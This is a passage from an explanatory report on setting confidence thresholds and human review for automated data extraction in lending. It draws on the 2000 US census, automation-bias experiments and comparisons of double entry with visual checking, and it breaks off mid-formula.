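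The loss $L$ varies widely between fields. Suppose a wrong gross monthly income costs a lender $500 on average, because it can lead to a loan that the borrower can't repay, and a wrong middle name costs $2, the price of correcting a letter. If a review costs $0.50 and catches 70% of errors, the threshold is 0.9986 for income and 0.64 for the middle name. A single threshold of 0.971 would send too few incomes to review and too many middle names. The loss also depends on how the lender uses the field. A wrong middle name could cost far more than $2 if the lender also uses it to screen customers against sanctions lists.

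*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of declining to answer depends on the individual case, so each case has its own threshold. For a lender, the loss from an error is what varies most. A 3% error in an income figure won't affect the decision if the income is well above what the loan requires, but it can if the income is only just above. However, the extracted figure may itself make a risky application look safe. If a payslip showing 3,450 is misread as 8,450, a rule that relaxed the threshold for safe-looking applications would let the error through. The lender would do better to use another source, such as the income stated on the application form, to judge how far the applicant's income exceeds the requirement.

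The same score can also be more reliable for some fields than for others. *Beyond Logprobs* found that its scores were well calibrated for numeric fields but too high for free text near the top of the scale, so an employer's name scored at 0.95 may be less reliable than a pay figure with the same score. Setting a separate threshold for each field would address this, but the lender would have to divide its labelled data among twenty fields, and rare fields may have too few errors to set a threshold.

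### From fields to files

A loan officer makes decisions about whole files. If each of a file's 20 fields is 99% accurate and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is $0.99^{20}$, or 82%, so about 18% of files contain at least one error. Reducing that share to 1% would require each field to be 99.95% accurate. The lender with 85% coverage and 70% detection has 2,990 errors in 10,000 files, so about 26% of its files would contain at least one error.

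In practice, errors tend to cluster in the same files. An extractor that is 99% accurate on each field makes an average of 0.2 errors per 20-field file. If no file had more than one error, 20% of files would contain an error. If the errors all came from blurred scans with four wrong fields each, only 5% of files would. Independent errors would affect about 18% of files, which is close to the worst case. Clustered errors are also easier to deal with if something about the whole file, such as a blurred image, shows that they are likely.

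Errors that are correlated across files are more troublesome. If a payroll provider moves the year-to-date column, the extractor may return the wrong income figure for every applicant whose employer uses that provider, yet the average error rate might barely change.

Harikrishnan and colleagues suggest accepting a document without review only when every field that the decision depends on clears its threshold, though they didn't test this. If each field clears its threshold in 85% of files and the scores are independent, only 4% of files would pass when the decision depends on all 20 fields, but 44% would pass when it depends on five. If each accepted field is 99% accurate, about 5% of the files that pass on five fields would have at least one error in those fields.

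### Thresholds with a promised error rate

A lender that can't put a price on errors may still be able to set a limit, such as 1% wrong among accepted fields. It can then take past fields with known answers and lower the threshold until 1% of the accepted ones are wrong. The resulting threshold tends to be too lenient, because it partly reflects luck in that particular set. Statisticians have two main ways to add a safety margin.

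A lender can test a candidate threshold using selective classification with guaranteed risk, a method that grew out of 2017 work by Geifman and El-Yaniv on neural networks that may decline to answer. The lender counts the errors among accepted fields in a labelled calibration set and calculates the highest true error rate that is still plausible given that count. The threshold passes only if this upper bound is within the lender's error limit. With 1,000 accepted fields, a 1% limit and 95% confidence, a threshold would pass with four errors but fail with five, an observed rate of only 0.5%. A lender that tries many thresholds has to apply a stricter test to each, because one of them could pass by luck.

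Conformal risk control promises an average instead. It requires a measure of harm that can't rise as the threshold gets stricter, and the error rate among accepted fields doesn't qualify, because a stricter threshold sometimes removes more right values than wrong ones. The share of all fields that are both accepted and wrong does qualify. If $E(t)$ is the number of such fields in a calibration set of $n$ at threshold $t$, the method picks the lowest threshold for which

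$$\frac{E(t) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

and the expected share of future fields that are accepted and wrong is then at most $\alpha$. The added 1 in the numerator treats the next field as if it were an error. With 1,999 calibration fields and a limit of 0.5%, the lender could allow nine accepted errors.

That limit applies to all fields, including those sent to review. At 85% coverage, 0.5% of all fields equals about 0.6% of accepted fields, but at 25% coverage it equals 2%. The limit is also guaranteed only on average across possible calibration sets, so the threshold from any one set may do worse, whereas the first method gives 95% confidence in the threshold actually chosen. Both calculations, as set out here, treat fields as independent. Twenty fields from one blurred payslip are closer to one observation than to twenty, so a lender should draw its calibration set by file and count the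 harm per file.

Both methods also assume that future documents resemble the calibration set, as they would if the set were drawn at random from old and new documents combined. A new form breaks this assumption, and an upgraded extractor or a dirty scanner can too. The calculation uses only the old labels, so it can't reveal the failure. A threshold of 0.90 failed in this way when Harikrishnan and colleagues applied it to shareholding notices.

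An overall error rate can hide such a failure. Suppose a new form makes up 5% of a lender's fields and, like those shareholding notices, has 34% of its fields accepted and 18% of those wrong. If the other 95% of fields still have 85% coverage and a 1% error rate, the error rate among all accepted fields rises only to 1.35%. The lender could easily put that rise down to chance, even though nearly one in five accepted values is wrong for customers who use the new form. Sending every unfamiliar form to a person until the lender has labelled enough examples is slower, but it avoids relying on a promised error rate that no longer applies.

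### When staffing sets the threshold

A threshold based on tolerated error keeps quality steady and lets the workload vary. If many bad scans arrive at once, more fields fall below the threshold and the queue grows. Some institutions instead set the threshold so that the queue matches the number of reviewers. The queue then stays the same length when documents get worse, and the extra errors pass without review. U.S. Bank, for example, capped its money-laundering alerts according to staffing (discussed in the section on review staff).

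The cost rule can be used to calculate the cost of a reviewer shortage. Suppose the lender with 70% detection can review only 10,000 fields instead of 30,000. It has to raise coverage from 85% to 95%, which saves $10,000 on reviews but adds $36,750 in error costs. Its total cost rises from $89,750 to $116,500. A lender that sets its threshold only by capacity never sees this increase, because its queue always looks under control.

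### The 2000 US census

The US Census Bureau used confidence scores to divide work between software and people in the 2000 census. Its *Census 2000 Data Capture* (2004) describes a system that scanned 152 million forms and was the bureau's first use of high-speed character recognition on handwritten answers. When the software's confidence in an answer was too low, a keyer looked at an image of that part of the form and typed the answer. The contract required the software to read correctly at least 98% of the alphabetic fields and 98.5% of the numeric fields it accepted, and required keyers to reach 96.5% accuracy.

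Two evaluations measured the results. For *Evaluation of the Quality of the Data Capture System*, Conklin (2003) had staff re-key a sample of about 1.5 million forms. Where the re-keyed data differed from the original capture, clerks judged what the respondent had meant. The Rochester Institute of Technology's research corporation checked samples of the live output, and the U.S. Census Bureau's report gives the corporation's figures.

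| | Conklin | Rochester figures |
|---|---|---|
| Write-in fields accepted by the machine | 78.9% | 81.2% in the first pass |
| Errors among accepted fields | 1.0–1.1% | 0.4% |
| Errors among keyed fields | 4.8–5.3% | under 2.2% |

The error rates differ partly because the Rochester team didn't count ambiguous handwriting as a keying error. Conklin also warns that the sample wasn't representative and that the rates are upper limits for the technology, since they include errors caused by the form's design and by confusing instructions to keyers. Both sets of figures nevertheless imply that around half of the remaining errors were in the fifth of the fields that people had typed. (This is rough because Conklin's rates are medians and the keyed rate includes check-boxes.) The figures don't show that the bureau should have accepted more machine readings. Keyers received the worst handwriting,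 so a fair comparison needs the error rate of the rejected machine readings, which these figures don't include.

The census also shows what happens when a threshold ignores how important a field is. Conklin counted a field as sent to keyers unnecessarily if the keyer typed exactly what the machine had already read, and found that this happened more often with names than with other fields. The worst cases were middle initials of people listed later on the form, and Conklin doubted that fixing this for a single letter was worth the cost. By contrast, the bureau considered race answers with several boxes marked so important that it sent them to keyers whatever the machine's confidence. The contractor reported that accuracy on these answers rose significantly as a result.

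Keyers made many errors in some income fields. They had to fill the field with eights if they couldn't determine the amount and with nines if it exceeded a limit. A keyer who mixed up the two codes turned an unreadable amount into a very high income. An internal memo from December 2000 reported an error rate of nearly 45% among income fields filled with nines. A stricter threshold would have made such mix-ups more common by sending more income fields to keyers.

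GAO's *2000 Census* (2000), a letter from the audit agency of the US Congress, reports that tests in late 1999 showed the Census Bureau couldn't process the forms fast enough to deliver population counts by the end of 2000. The bureau split the work by field. It first captured only the data needed to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states, then captured the rest of the long form, including income, in a second pass. The change cost an estimated $45 million, but the bureau didn't have to accept doubtful readings of the most urgent fields to meet its deadline.

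In the second pass, the share of write-in fields that the machine accepted fell to 64.8%, and the share going to keyers rose from 19% to 35%. The U.S. Census Bureau attributes this to harder answers on the long form. Forecasts of keying speed were wrong in both directions. The bureau had adopted the two passes because its original estimates were too high, but in an August 2000 test of the second pass, GAO found that keyers made 7,513 keystrokes an hour, compared with 4,400 in the revised model.

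## Do reviewers notice errors in fields that are already filled in?

The cost calculations so far have assumed that reviewers catch 70% or 95% of the wrong values they see. In an experiment that closely resembles a lender's review screen, people caught 82% of altered digits but only 31% of the errors they could not recognise without knowing a rule. A review team's average detection rate can therefore greatly overstate how many errors they catch in some fields.

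### Emissions figures with planted errors

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 online workers in the United States ten tables from company reports. A sentence above each table gave the company's greenhouse gas emissions for one year and one category, "according to the AI", and the workers had to say whether the figure was correct. The rules for what counted as correct were at the bottom of every screen. The researchers had written the figures themselves, without an AI, and planted the kinds of error that language models had made on similar tables, so they knew the right answer in every case.

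The experiment varied three things independently, which made eight groups. Some workers had to type the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong, while others only had to mark it. The first three figures each worker saw were either all correct or all wrong. Half the workers learned beforehand that the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of £0.75 on top of their £1.95 pay. Beck and colleagues scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

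These are the catch rates for each kind of error, with payslip equivalents added for comparison:

| Planted error | Share caught | Similar error on a payslip |
|---|---|---|
| Altered digit | 82% | 3,450 entered as 8,450 |
| Value from the wrong year or category | about 77% | Year-to-date total entered as monthly pay |
| Value that breaks the rules for what counts | 31% | One-off bonus entered as regular monthly income |

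A lender's detection rate therefore depends on the mix of errors its extractor makes. If half are altered digits, 40% come from the wrong cell and 10% break a rule, reviewers would catch an average of 75% at these rates. If half break a rule and the rest are split evenly between the other two kinds, they would catch 55%. A better extractor could make fewer errors and still lower the detection rate, because the remaining errors may be harder for reviewers to notice.

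*Who Fails Where?* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. A language model extracting data from ultrasound reports got 97.3% of dates and 92.7% of numbers right, but only 77.3% of categories and 80.0% of free-text fields. Errors in dates and numbers were mostly mechanical. In the other fields, the model misread negations or the doctor's meaning and returned values that looked normal.

Lack of knowledge also made workers reject correct values. One table, from BlackBerry, had a correct figure, but to recognise it as correct, workers had to know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% handled it correctly.

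The experiment can't show how many mistakes the suggested figures caused, because every worker saw a suggested figure. Someone who doesn't know the rule would probably enter a wrong value on a blank form too. The catch rates measure how well people check a filled-in value, and workers may have missed some errors because the task was difficult.

### The effect of having to type a correction

The paper's abstract stresses that requiring a correct value made workers more likely to accept wrong figures. Yet accuracy was 68% among workers who had to type a correction and 66% among those who didn't, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028). Both results can be true because accuracy combines two kinds of mistake. With four wrong figures and three right ones,

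$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{4(1-u) + 3(1-o)}{7}$$

where $u$ is the share of wrong figures that workers accepted (undercorrection) and $o$ the share of right ones that they rejected (overcorrection).

Having to type a value made workers less willing to mark anything as wrong, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. This can raise overall accuracy. For illustration, if undercorrection rose by 3 percentage points and overcorrection fell by 9, accuracy would rise by (27 − 12)/7, or about 2 points. When Beck and colleagues ran a regression that controlled for workers' characteristics and time spent, the requirement still reduced corrections and overcorrections, but accuracy no longer differed. There is therefore only weak evidence that the requirement improves accuracy or that it does harm overall.

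For a lender, accepting a wrong income usually does more harm than rejecting a right one. Rejecting a right one may waste only a few seconds, because a reviewer who goes back to the payslip for the correct figure may find that it matches the one on the screen. Lenders can't simply drop the requirement to correct rejected values, since someone has to supply the new ones. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether values are right and another correct those the first group rejects, so that rejecting a value takes no more work than accepting it.

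The bonus had no clear effect on accuracy. It was small and went only to the top 10%, so the result is weak evidence about bonuses in general. The workers may also have already been trying as hard as they could.

Attitudes to AI were more closely linked to performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had completed a survey about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall, although the sceptics rejected more correct figures. This is a correlation, so persuading a reviewer to distrust the software might not help. But a lender that chooses the people keenest on the new system as reviewers may be choosing those who miss the most errors.

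### Why people accept wrong values

The simplest explanation is that reviewers are saving effort. They can accept a pre-filled value with one click, but to check it they have to find the right place on the page, and to change it they also have to type. In the study by Beck and colleagues, workers spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest. They spent almost the same time on wrong figures as on right ones, on average 54 and 55 seconds respectively.

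Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgements to move towards a number they have already seen. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of cancerous cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an estimate from a real AI system. In each round, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each.

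The final estimates were close to a weighted average, with a weight of 0.55 on the expert's own earlier estimate and 0.44 on the AI's. If an expert first said 20% and the AI said 40%, the final estimate would be about 29%. Such a shift could change whether the answer was correct, because Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a cutoff for a type of genetic test. The weight on the AI's estimate was 0.41 without a time limit and 0.48 with one.

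In 38 of the 560 judgements made with AI, or 7%, an expert who had been right without it switched to the wrong side of the cutoff in agreement with the AI. In another 29, the expert switched from wrong to right in agreement with the AI. The 7% understates the risk from bad advice, because the 560 include every case where the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. However, no group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 answers might have changed anyway. The AI still improved the estimates overall, reducing the average distance from the true percentage from 13.6 to 11.7 points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one.

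A reviewer deciding whether a printed payslip reads 3,450 or 8,450 has no reason to pick a number in between, so there is less room for anchoring. Anchoring should matter more when the reviewer has to estimate, for example when working out a self-employed borrower's typical monthly income from a year of irregular deposits. A reviewer who would have estimated 3,000 might settle on 3,500 after seeing the machine's 4,000, without ever noticing an error.

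A long run of correct values could also build trust and make reviewers careless. Beck and colleagues found no sign of this, since workers performed about the same whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. But three figures is a short run. If errors were evenly spread in the running example, reviewers would see about six correct values between errors, and staff who sampled auto-accepted fields would see 99. The workers also checked only ten tables in one sitting, so the study doesn't show how reviewers would perform after a month of such runs.

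### When errors are rare

*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed that people are worse at finding things that seldom appear, which is a problem for anyone searching luggage for knives or mammograms for tumours. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) gives the miss rates as 7% when half the images contained a target and 30% when only 1% did. One explanation is that when targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one. A reviewer who expects no errors might likewise look more briefly at the payslip and read an unclear digit as the one already on the screen.

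Some of these misses may be slips of the hand. Someone who has pressed "no" fifty times may press it again before registering what they saw. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that letting people correct their last response readily reduced misses. But slips can't explain every miss, because participants still missed cancers when Kunar and colleagues let them correct their last response.

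Comparing a value with a known place on a page is more like comparing a face with an identity document, which some CDD teams also do, than like searching an image for a knife. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* describes an earlier experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed 25% of mismatched faces when half the pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50% when only 10% were. Digits are easier to compare than strangers' faces, so the size of the effect may be different for extracted data.

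In the running example, 14% of the fields in the review queue are wrong, compared with 1% of the auto-accepted ones. The queue's error rate is much higher than the 1% condition in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, but not much higher than the 10% condition with faces. Four of the seven figures that counted in Beck and colleagues' study were wrong. If rarity affects field checking in the same way, their workers probably caught a larger share of errors than a lender's reviewers would in the queue, and the gap would probably be wider when sampling auto-accepted fields.

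The threshold also changes how rare errors are in the queue:

| Coverage | Fields sent to review | Share of those that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10,000 | 22% |
| 85% | 30,000 | 14% |
| 60% | 80,000 | 7% |
| 0% | 200,000 | 3% |

The cost comparison in the previous section assumed the same detection rate at every level of coverage. If detection fell from 70% to 65% when the lender reduced coverage from 85% to 60%, the total cost at 60% would be about $99,800 instead of $92,875. The cheapest threshold would then send fewer fields to review than it would with a fixed detection rate. Full review would still leave fewer errors than 85% coverage unless the detection rate fell to about 50%.

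The rarity of errors matters most when staff sample auto-accepted fields to find out how many are wrong. Suppose a sample of 2,000 fields contains 20 errors, or 1%. Staff who miss 30% of the errors find 14 and report an error rate of 0.7%. Software that sets thresholds from these results, as Hyperscience's does, would treat the six missed errors as correct values and might set its thresholds too low.

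Even when a queue has many errors, some kinds of error can be very rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who corrects smudged digits all day could easily overlook the one payslip in a thousand that is in a foreign currency.

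### Experienced staff on their own work

Results from online workers may exaggerate the problem. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that didn't. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's crowdwork site on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks that matched their real work, three studies found much weaker bias and four found none. (The subtotals for studies that found bias add up to ten, so the counts are slightly unreliable.)

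Ziadeh and Knoche think that people with no reason to care about a task do the minimum. Another possible reason for the bias is that most of the studies that found it asked for predictions, which are harder to check than facts about the present. If either explanation is right, bank reviewers should show less bias, because their job is to check and they can compare most values directly with a document. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts with more years in the job relied less on the AI's estimate.

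Experience doesn't always protect people, however. *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) found that security professionals failed to detect fake IDs when fakes were rare. Experience may help people resist a bad suggestion but do little to keep them alert through hundreds of genuine documents. A reviewer who knows the rules for counting income should catch far more than 31% of rule errors, yet could still pass a misread digit late in the afternoon.

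Neither Beck and colleagues nor Rosbach and colleagues tested working bank analysts. Beck and colleagues leave open whether loan officers behave the same way when rejecting an AI's credit recommendation requires extra paperwork. A lender can get a better estimate of how often its reviewers notice errors by planting known errors in its own queue, as long as they include misplaced values and broken rules as well as altered digits.

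### Changes to the screen and the queue

Many review tools highlight the part of the page from which the extractor took a value. *Who Fails Where?* recommends linking each value to its source text so that reviewers can check the meaning without rereading the whole report. Highlighting should help reviewers catch misread digits, because they see 3,450 in the image next to 8,450 in the box. But it could make wrong-cell errors harder to notice. If the extractor took the year-to-date total by mistake, the highlighted amount still matches the value in the box. Ziadeh and Knoche warn that tired users may look only at what the AI has highlighted. A wider highlight that includes the column headings and neighbouring amounts would show reviewers other amounts the extractor could have taken.

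Search experiments offer little support for curbing haste by making reviewers wait before they can approve a value. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) notes that people still missed targets more often when they were rare, even when they had to wait before responding or when an eye tracker was used to show them which parts of the display they hadn't looked at. In Beck and colleagues' regression, workers who took longer overall caught more errors but also rejected more correct values. That doesn't mean a forced delay would make reviewers more careful, since they could spend the extra seconds thinking about something else.

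Making errors less rare has worked better. Becker and colleagues asked students to look for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. In some blocks, they added 50 displays with known answers and told the students the answer after each one. In one version, all 50 contained a T and were scattered through the block. In another, half contained a T and all 50 came in a single batch. Both versions increased the share of Ts that students found in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Further experiments suggested that the extra Ts helped by making the letter seem more common, and that the feedback alone didn't explain the gain.

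The benefit was mostly limited to the kind of target added. When participants looked for both Ts and Os, adding mainly Ts improved detection of Ts more than Os. A lender that plants only misread digits shouldn't expect its reviewers to get better at spotting year-to-date totals. Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier test of seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people screen the images.

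A lender could raise the apparent error rate without planting errors if it mixed its sample of auto-accepted fields into the ordinary queue. If it added the 2,000 sampled fields to the 30,000 already in the queue, 13.5% of the values would be wrong, and reviewers would have no reason to treat the sampled fields as safe. This would work only if the screen hid the confidence scores, since a score of 0.99 would identify a sampled field. Hiding the scores has a drawback in the ordinary queue, where a low score might prompt a closer look. But reviewers would lose little on an unfamiliar form, where scores barely separate right values from wrong ones.

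Telling reviewers why their work matters is inexpensive and may help them miss fewer errors. Kunar and colleagues found that untrained participants missed fewer cancers in mammograms when the instructions emphasised the task's medical importance. Signing a pledge to do their best made no difference on mammograms. Falsely telling participants that they were missing more cancers than most people also reduced misses, but it increased false alarms because they became more willing to report a cancer. They didn't get better at telling mammograms with cancer from those without. Each group had only 20 people, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

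Reviewers can also enter a value themselves before they see the machine's. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation before forming their own view, and that letting them form a view first can lead to more accurate decisions. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) used this order to collect comparisons of methods from research papers. People extracted the data, GPT-4 checked their entries against the papers, and a person settled any disagreement. The aim was to avoid automation bias, and the paper doesn't present the work as a test of whether this order helps. For a lender, this order means paying someone to enter the value again, so it makes sense only if it catches enough errors that checking a pre-filled value would miss.

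## Is it better to key a field again or to check the value shown?

A reviewer who types a value from the document without seeing the extractor's version usually leaves fewer errors than one who compares the two by eye. Experiments with students have consistently found this, but estimates of the gap vary widely. Typing also takes longer, so most lenders have a reason to re-key only the fields where an error is expensive.

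### Three ways to check a payslip

An extractor might read gross pay of 3,450 on a payslip as 8,450. In pre-filled review, if the reviewer glances at the 8,450 and clicks "accept", the error enters the records with no sign that it is wrong.

In blind re-keying, the keyer reads a figure such as 3,450 from the payslip image and types it into an empty box. The software puts this value and the extractor's value in the same format, so that 3450 and 3,450.00 count as equal, and then compares them. If they match, it saves the value. If they differ, someone goes back to the payslip and decides which is right. Unless the software keeps the extractor's value for this comparison, a keyer's typing mistake goes straight into the records.

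The third method is reading aloud. In *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking* (Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues, 2011), an administrator read the values on a paper form aloud while a participant followed on the screen and said "verify" to hear a value again. One person can also do this alone by reading each value on the page aloud and then looking at the screen.

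Re-keying exposes errors without the keyer having to suspect them, because the keyer must read the number to type it and the software then compares the entry with the extracted value. People miss more errors when errors are rare, and re-keying should reduce this problem too, although none of the experiments below tested that.

### When both readings are wrong

Re-keying misses an error when the keyer enters the same wrong value as the extractor. Typing slips rarely cause this. If a keyer mistypes 0.3% of values and each of the nine wrong digits is equally likely, the keyer would repeat the extractor's incorrect 8 about once in 3,000 attempts. Typing slips would therefore hide about two of the 6,000 errors in the running example.

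A bigger problem is that the keyer and the extractor can make the same mistake for the same reason. Both may read a badly smudged 3 as an 8, or read 03/04 as 3 April when the document means 4 March. Re-keying would also catch few of the rule errors that most people missed in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, since a keyer who doesn't know how the lender counts income may include a one-off bonus, as the extractor did.

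Let $s$ be the share of the extractor's errors that the keyer repeats exactly, and $r$ the share of the remaining errors that people settle correctly once the mismatch appears. The detection rate is then

$$d = (1 - s)\,r$$

If the keyer repeats 10% of the errors and people settle 97% of the others correctly, the detection rate is about 87%.

Settling mismatches between two entries can introduce errors too. Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, planted errors in 20 data sheets and asked 412 students to find and correct them. When students who retyped the data left an error, they had always made the two versions match each other instead of the original sheet. Some introduced new errors in doing so. Barchard and colleagues suggest giving mismatches to a new person. A lender could also hide which value came from the machine,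 so that the person settling the mismatch has no reason to favour it.

Comparing two people's entries can't reveal an error if both made the same one. In four drug trials described by Vlaminck, Cools and colleagues (2020) in *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, two clerks separately typed counts of parasite eggs from paper forms. Software found 201 mismatches in 28,980 entries, about 0.7%, and staff went back to the forms to settle them. The comparison would have missed any count that both clerks misread in the same way. *Paper Survey Data Entry*, a guide from the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, requires staff to enter every paper dataset twice and reconcile the two versions before a separate team does an audit.

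### Experiments with students

Researchers usually call blind re-keying "double entry" and checking by eye "visual checking". Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 students to type 30 data sheets once, to type them once and check them visually, or to use double entry. Visual checking left about 31 times as many errors as double entry (2,958% more), and wasn't significantly better than typing the data once with no check.

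These students were checking their own work, and someone who has just typed a number may see what they meant to type. A bank's reviewer instead checks a value that a machine produced. Johnson and colleagues came closer to the reviewer's task by planting errors in data already in the computer. Each participant checked 20 sheets of 34 items, or 680 entries.

| Method | Participants | Average errors left | Share of entries |
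|---|---|---|---|
| Double entry | 19 | 0.47 | 0.07% |
| Reading aloud | 7 | 1.14 | 0.17% |
| Visual checking | 12 | 12.42 | 1.83% |

By these averages, visual checking left about 26 times as many errors as double entry. The abstract gives 14 times, which doesn't fit the averages. The difference between those two methods was statistically significant, but too few people read aloud to show whether that method differed from either of the others. Johnson and colleagues had to abandon their planned statistical test because results varied much more in some groups than in others. The visual checking group had only 12 people, so a few who barely looked at the sheets could have raised its average.

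*Full speed ahead* (Angosta, Ebmeyer and colleagues, 2016) found signs of such a pattern among 154 students using four checking methods. Many corrected every error, while the least accurate spent very little time on the task. The overall correlation between time and accuracy was weak (0.14) and not statistically significant. Extra time also doesn't seem to explain all of double entry's advantage. *Visual Checking* (Erosa, Anderson and colleagues, 2012), a comparison of 188 people, found that double entry still corrected more errors after controlling for time spent.

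Later results suggest a smaller gap. Maxim, Curtis and colleagues (2015), in *Double Entry*, gave 101 students 20 sheets of 26 items with planted errors. Visual checking left 2.4 times as many errors as double entry. Reading aloud left twice as many without a partner and 4.7 times as many with one. The double-entry software also flagged values outside an allowed range, which may explain part of its advantage.

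Barchard and Verenikina published a comparison of double entry, visual checking and reading aloud in 2013. According to Maxim and colleagues, visual checking and reading aloud left 20% more errors than double entry. This is hard to reconcile with the 26-fold difference found in 2011, when data collection was still under way for what was probably the same study. Either the gap shrank greatly as more people took part, or Maxim and colleagues' summary is wrong. All the experiments described so far came from one laboratory at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, and some of their samples probably overlap, so they don't independently confirm one another.

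In 2003, Kawado and colleagues tested paid professionals entering medical data. Maxim and colleagues report that double entry detected 69.0% of errors in that study and reading aloud detected 39.9%. Double entry again did better, but it missed almost a third, far from the near-perfect results in the table.

### Why the gap is smaller in clinical research

Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, combined error rates from papers published between 1978 and 2008. They found 93 papers and excluded a few extreme results before averaging the rest.

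| Method | Pooled error rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Finding values in medical records | 6.57% | 5.51–7.72% |
| Optical scanning | 0.74% | 0.21–1.60% |
| Single entry from a structured form | 0.29% | 0.24–0.35% |
| Double entry from a structured form | 0.14% | 0.08–0.20% |

Double entry halves the error rate here, whereas in the 2011 experiments it cut the number of errors by more than 95%. The results differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. Garza and colleagues measured how many errors remained in real databases, and typists copying from a clear form make few errors to begin with. Johnson and colleagues planted errors, so a careless checker could leave far more behind. Their double-entry group finished with an error rate of 0.07%, not far from the pooled 0.14%. Most of the contrast comes from the methods that double entry was compared with, which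 were visual checking at 1.83% in the experiments and single entry at 0.29% in the databases.

The pooled figures also come mostly from different projects, and only eight papers had a comparison group. A team that typed its data once may have been unusually careful or used software that rejected impossible values. How errors are counted can by itself change an error rate by a factor of two or more, and projects with high error rates are less likely to publish them. Garza and colleagues expect these biases to make the methods look more alike than they are.

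*Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms* (Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen, 2012) supports this. It compared the three methods on the same questionnaires from 200 hip-surgery patients. In 21,608 check-box fields, single entry produced eight errors, while double entry and scanning software that sent unclear answers to a person produced one each. The software did worse on a handwritten score from 0 to 100. It sent 20% of those scores to a person and still got three out of 99 wrong, compared with two for single entry and one for double entry, although these numbers are too small to rank the methods.

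Most errors that survive double entry probably come from both typists misreading a field in the same way, or from mismatches being settled wrongly. If two typists each made independent errors in 0.29% of fields, both would be wrong in only about 0.0008% of them. The pooled error rate after double entry is more than 150 times that, though differences between projects may explain some of the excess.

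Copying a number from a labelled box on a form is also easier than much of a lender's work. Working out a self-employed applicant's income from a year of bank statements is more like searching medical records, where the error rate was 6.57%. Two people can easily misinterpret the same deposit.

A single error can also matter more in lending than in research. Vlaminck and colleagues found that correcting the mismatched entries left their main results largely unchanged, because a few wrong counts have little effect on an average. A lender decides on one applicant at a time, so a wrong income figure can change the decision even if the average across all applicants is nearly exact.

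### The case for showing the value

The best evidence for pre-filled review comes from researchers who extract data from published studies. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared two methods of extracting data for six systematic reviews, which combine the results of existing research. With the first method, a version of Anthropic's model Claude extracted the data and a person verified it. With the second, people did all the work. The reviews covered 63 studies and 9,341 items of data.

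| | Model with human verification | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Values present in the studies that it extracted correctly | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Extracted values that were correct | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Missed items were the most common error in both. Using the model saved a median of 41 minutes per study, or roughly 17 seconds per item at about 148 items per study, though Gartlehner and colleagues had trouble tracking time consistently. A preprint of the study, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, describes the standard for judging accuracy as "enhanced human data extraction", so the accuracy figures depend partly on human judgement.

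This is good evidence that showing people a model's values doesn't have to make the final data worse. It is weaker evidence against re-keying, because neither method had a person enter the values without seeing the model's and then had software compare the two. We also can't tell from the results how many of the model's errors the verifiers caught.

The work differs from a bank's in other ways. A research article may run to many pages, so a model can save time by finding 148 items in it, whereas a payslip is usually one page. If the model misses something in an article, a verifier has to search for it, but a lender's software can flag an empty income field. The models were Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now well out of date. Newer models may make fewer errors, but a lender can't infer from that whether its reviewers will notice the ones that remain.

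### Re-keying only the important fields

In the experiment by Maxim and colleagues, double entry took 45% longer than visual checking and 60% longer than reading aloud with a partner. But partner reading requires two people, so it used about 25% more staff time than double entry. It also left 4.7 times as many errors, so a lender has little reason to choose it.

For the choice between pre-filled review and blind re-keying, let $R_F$ and $R_B$ be their costs per field, and $d_F$ and $d_B$ their detection rates. As before, $p$ is the probability that the extractor's value is correct and $L$ is the loss from an error. Re-keying is worth the extra money when

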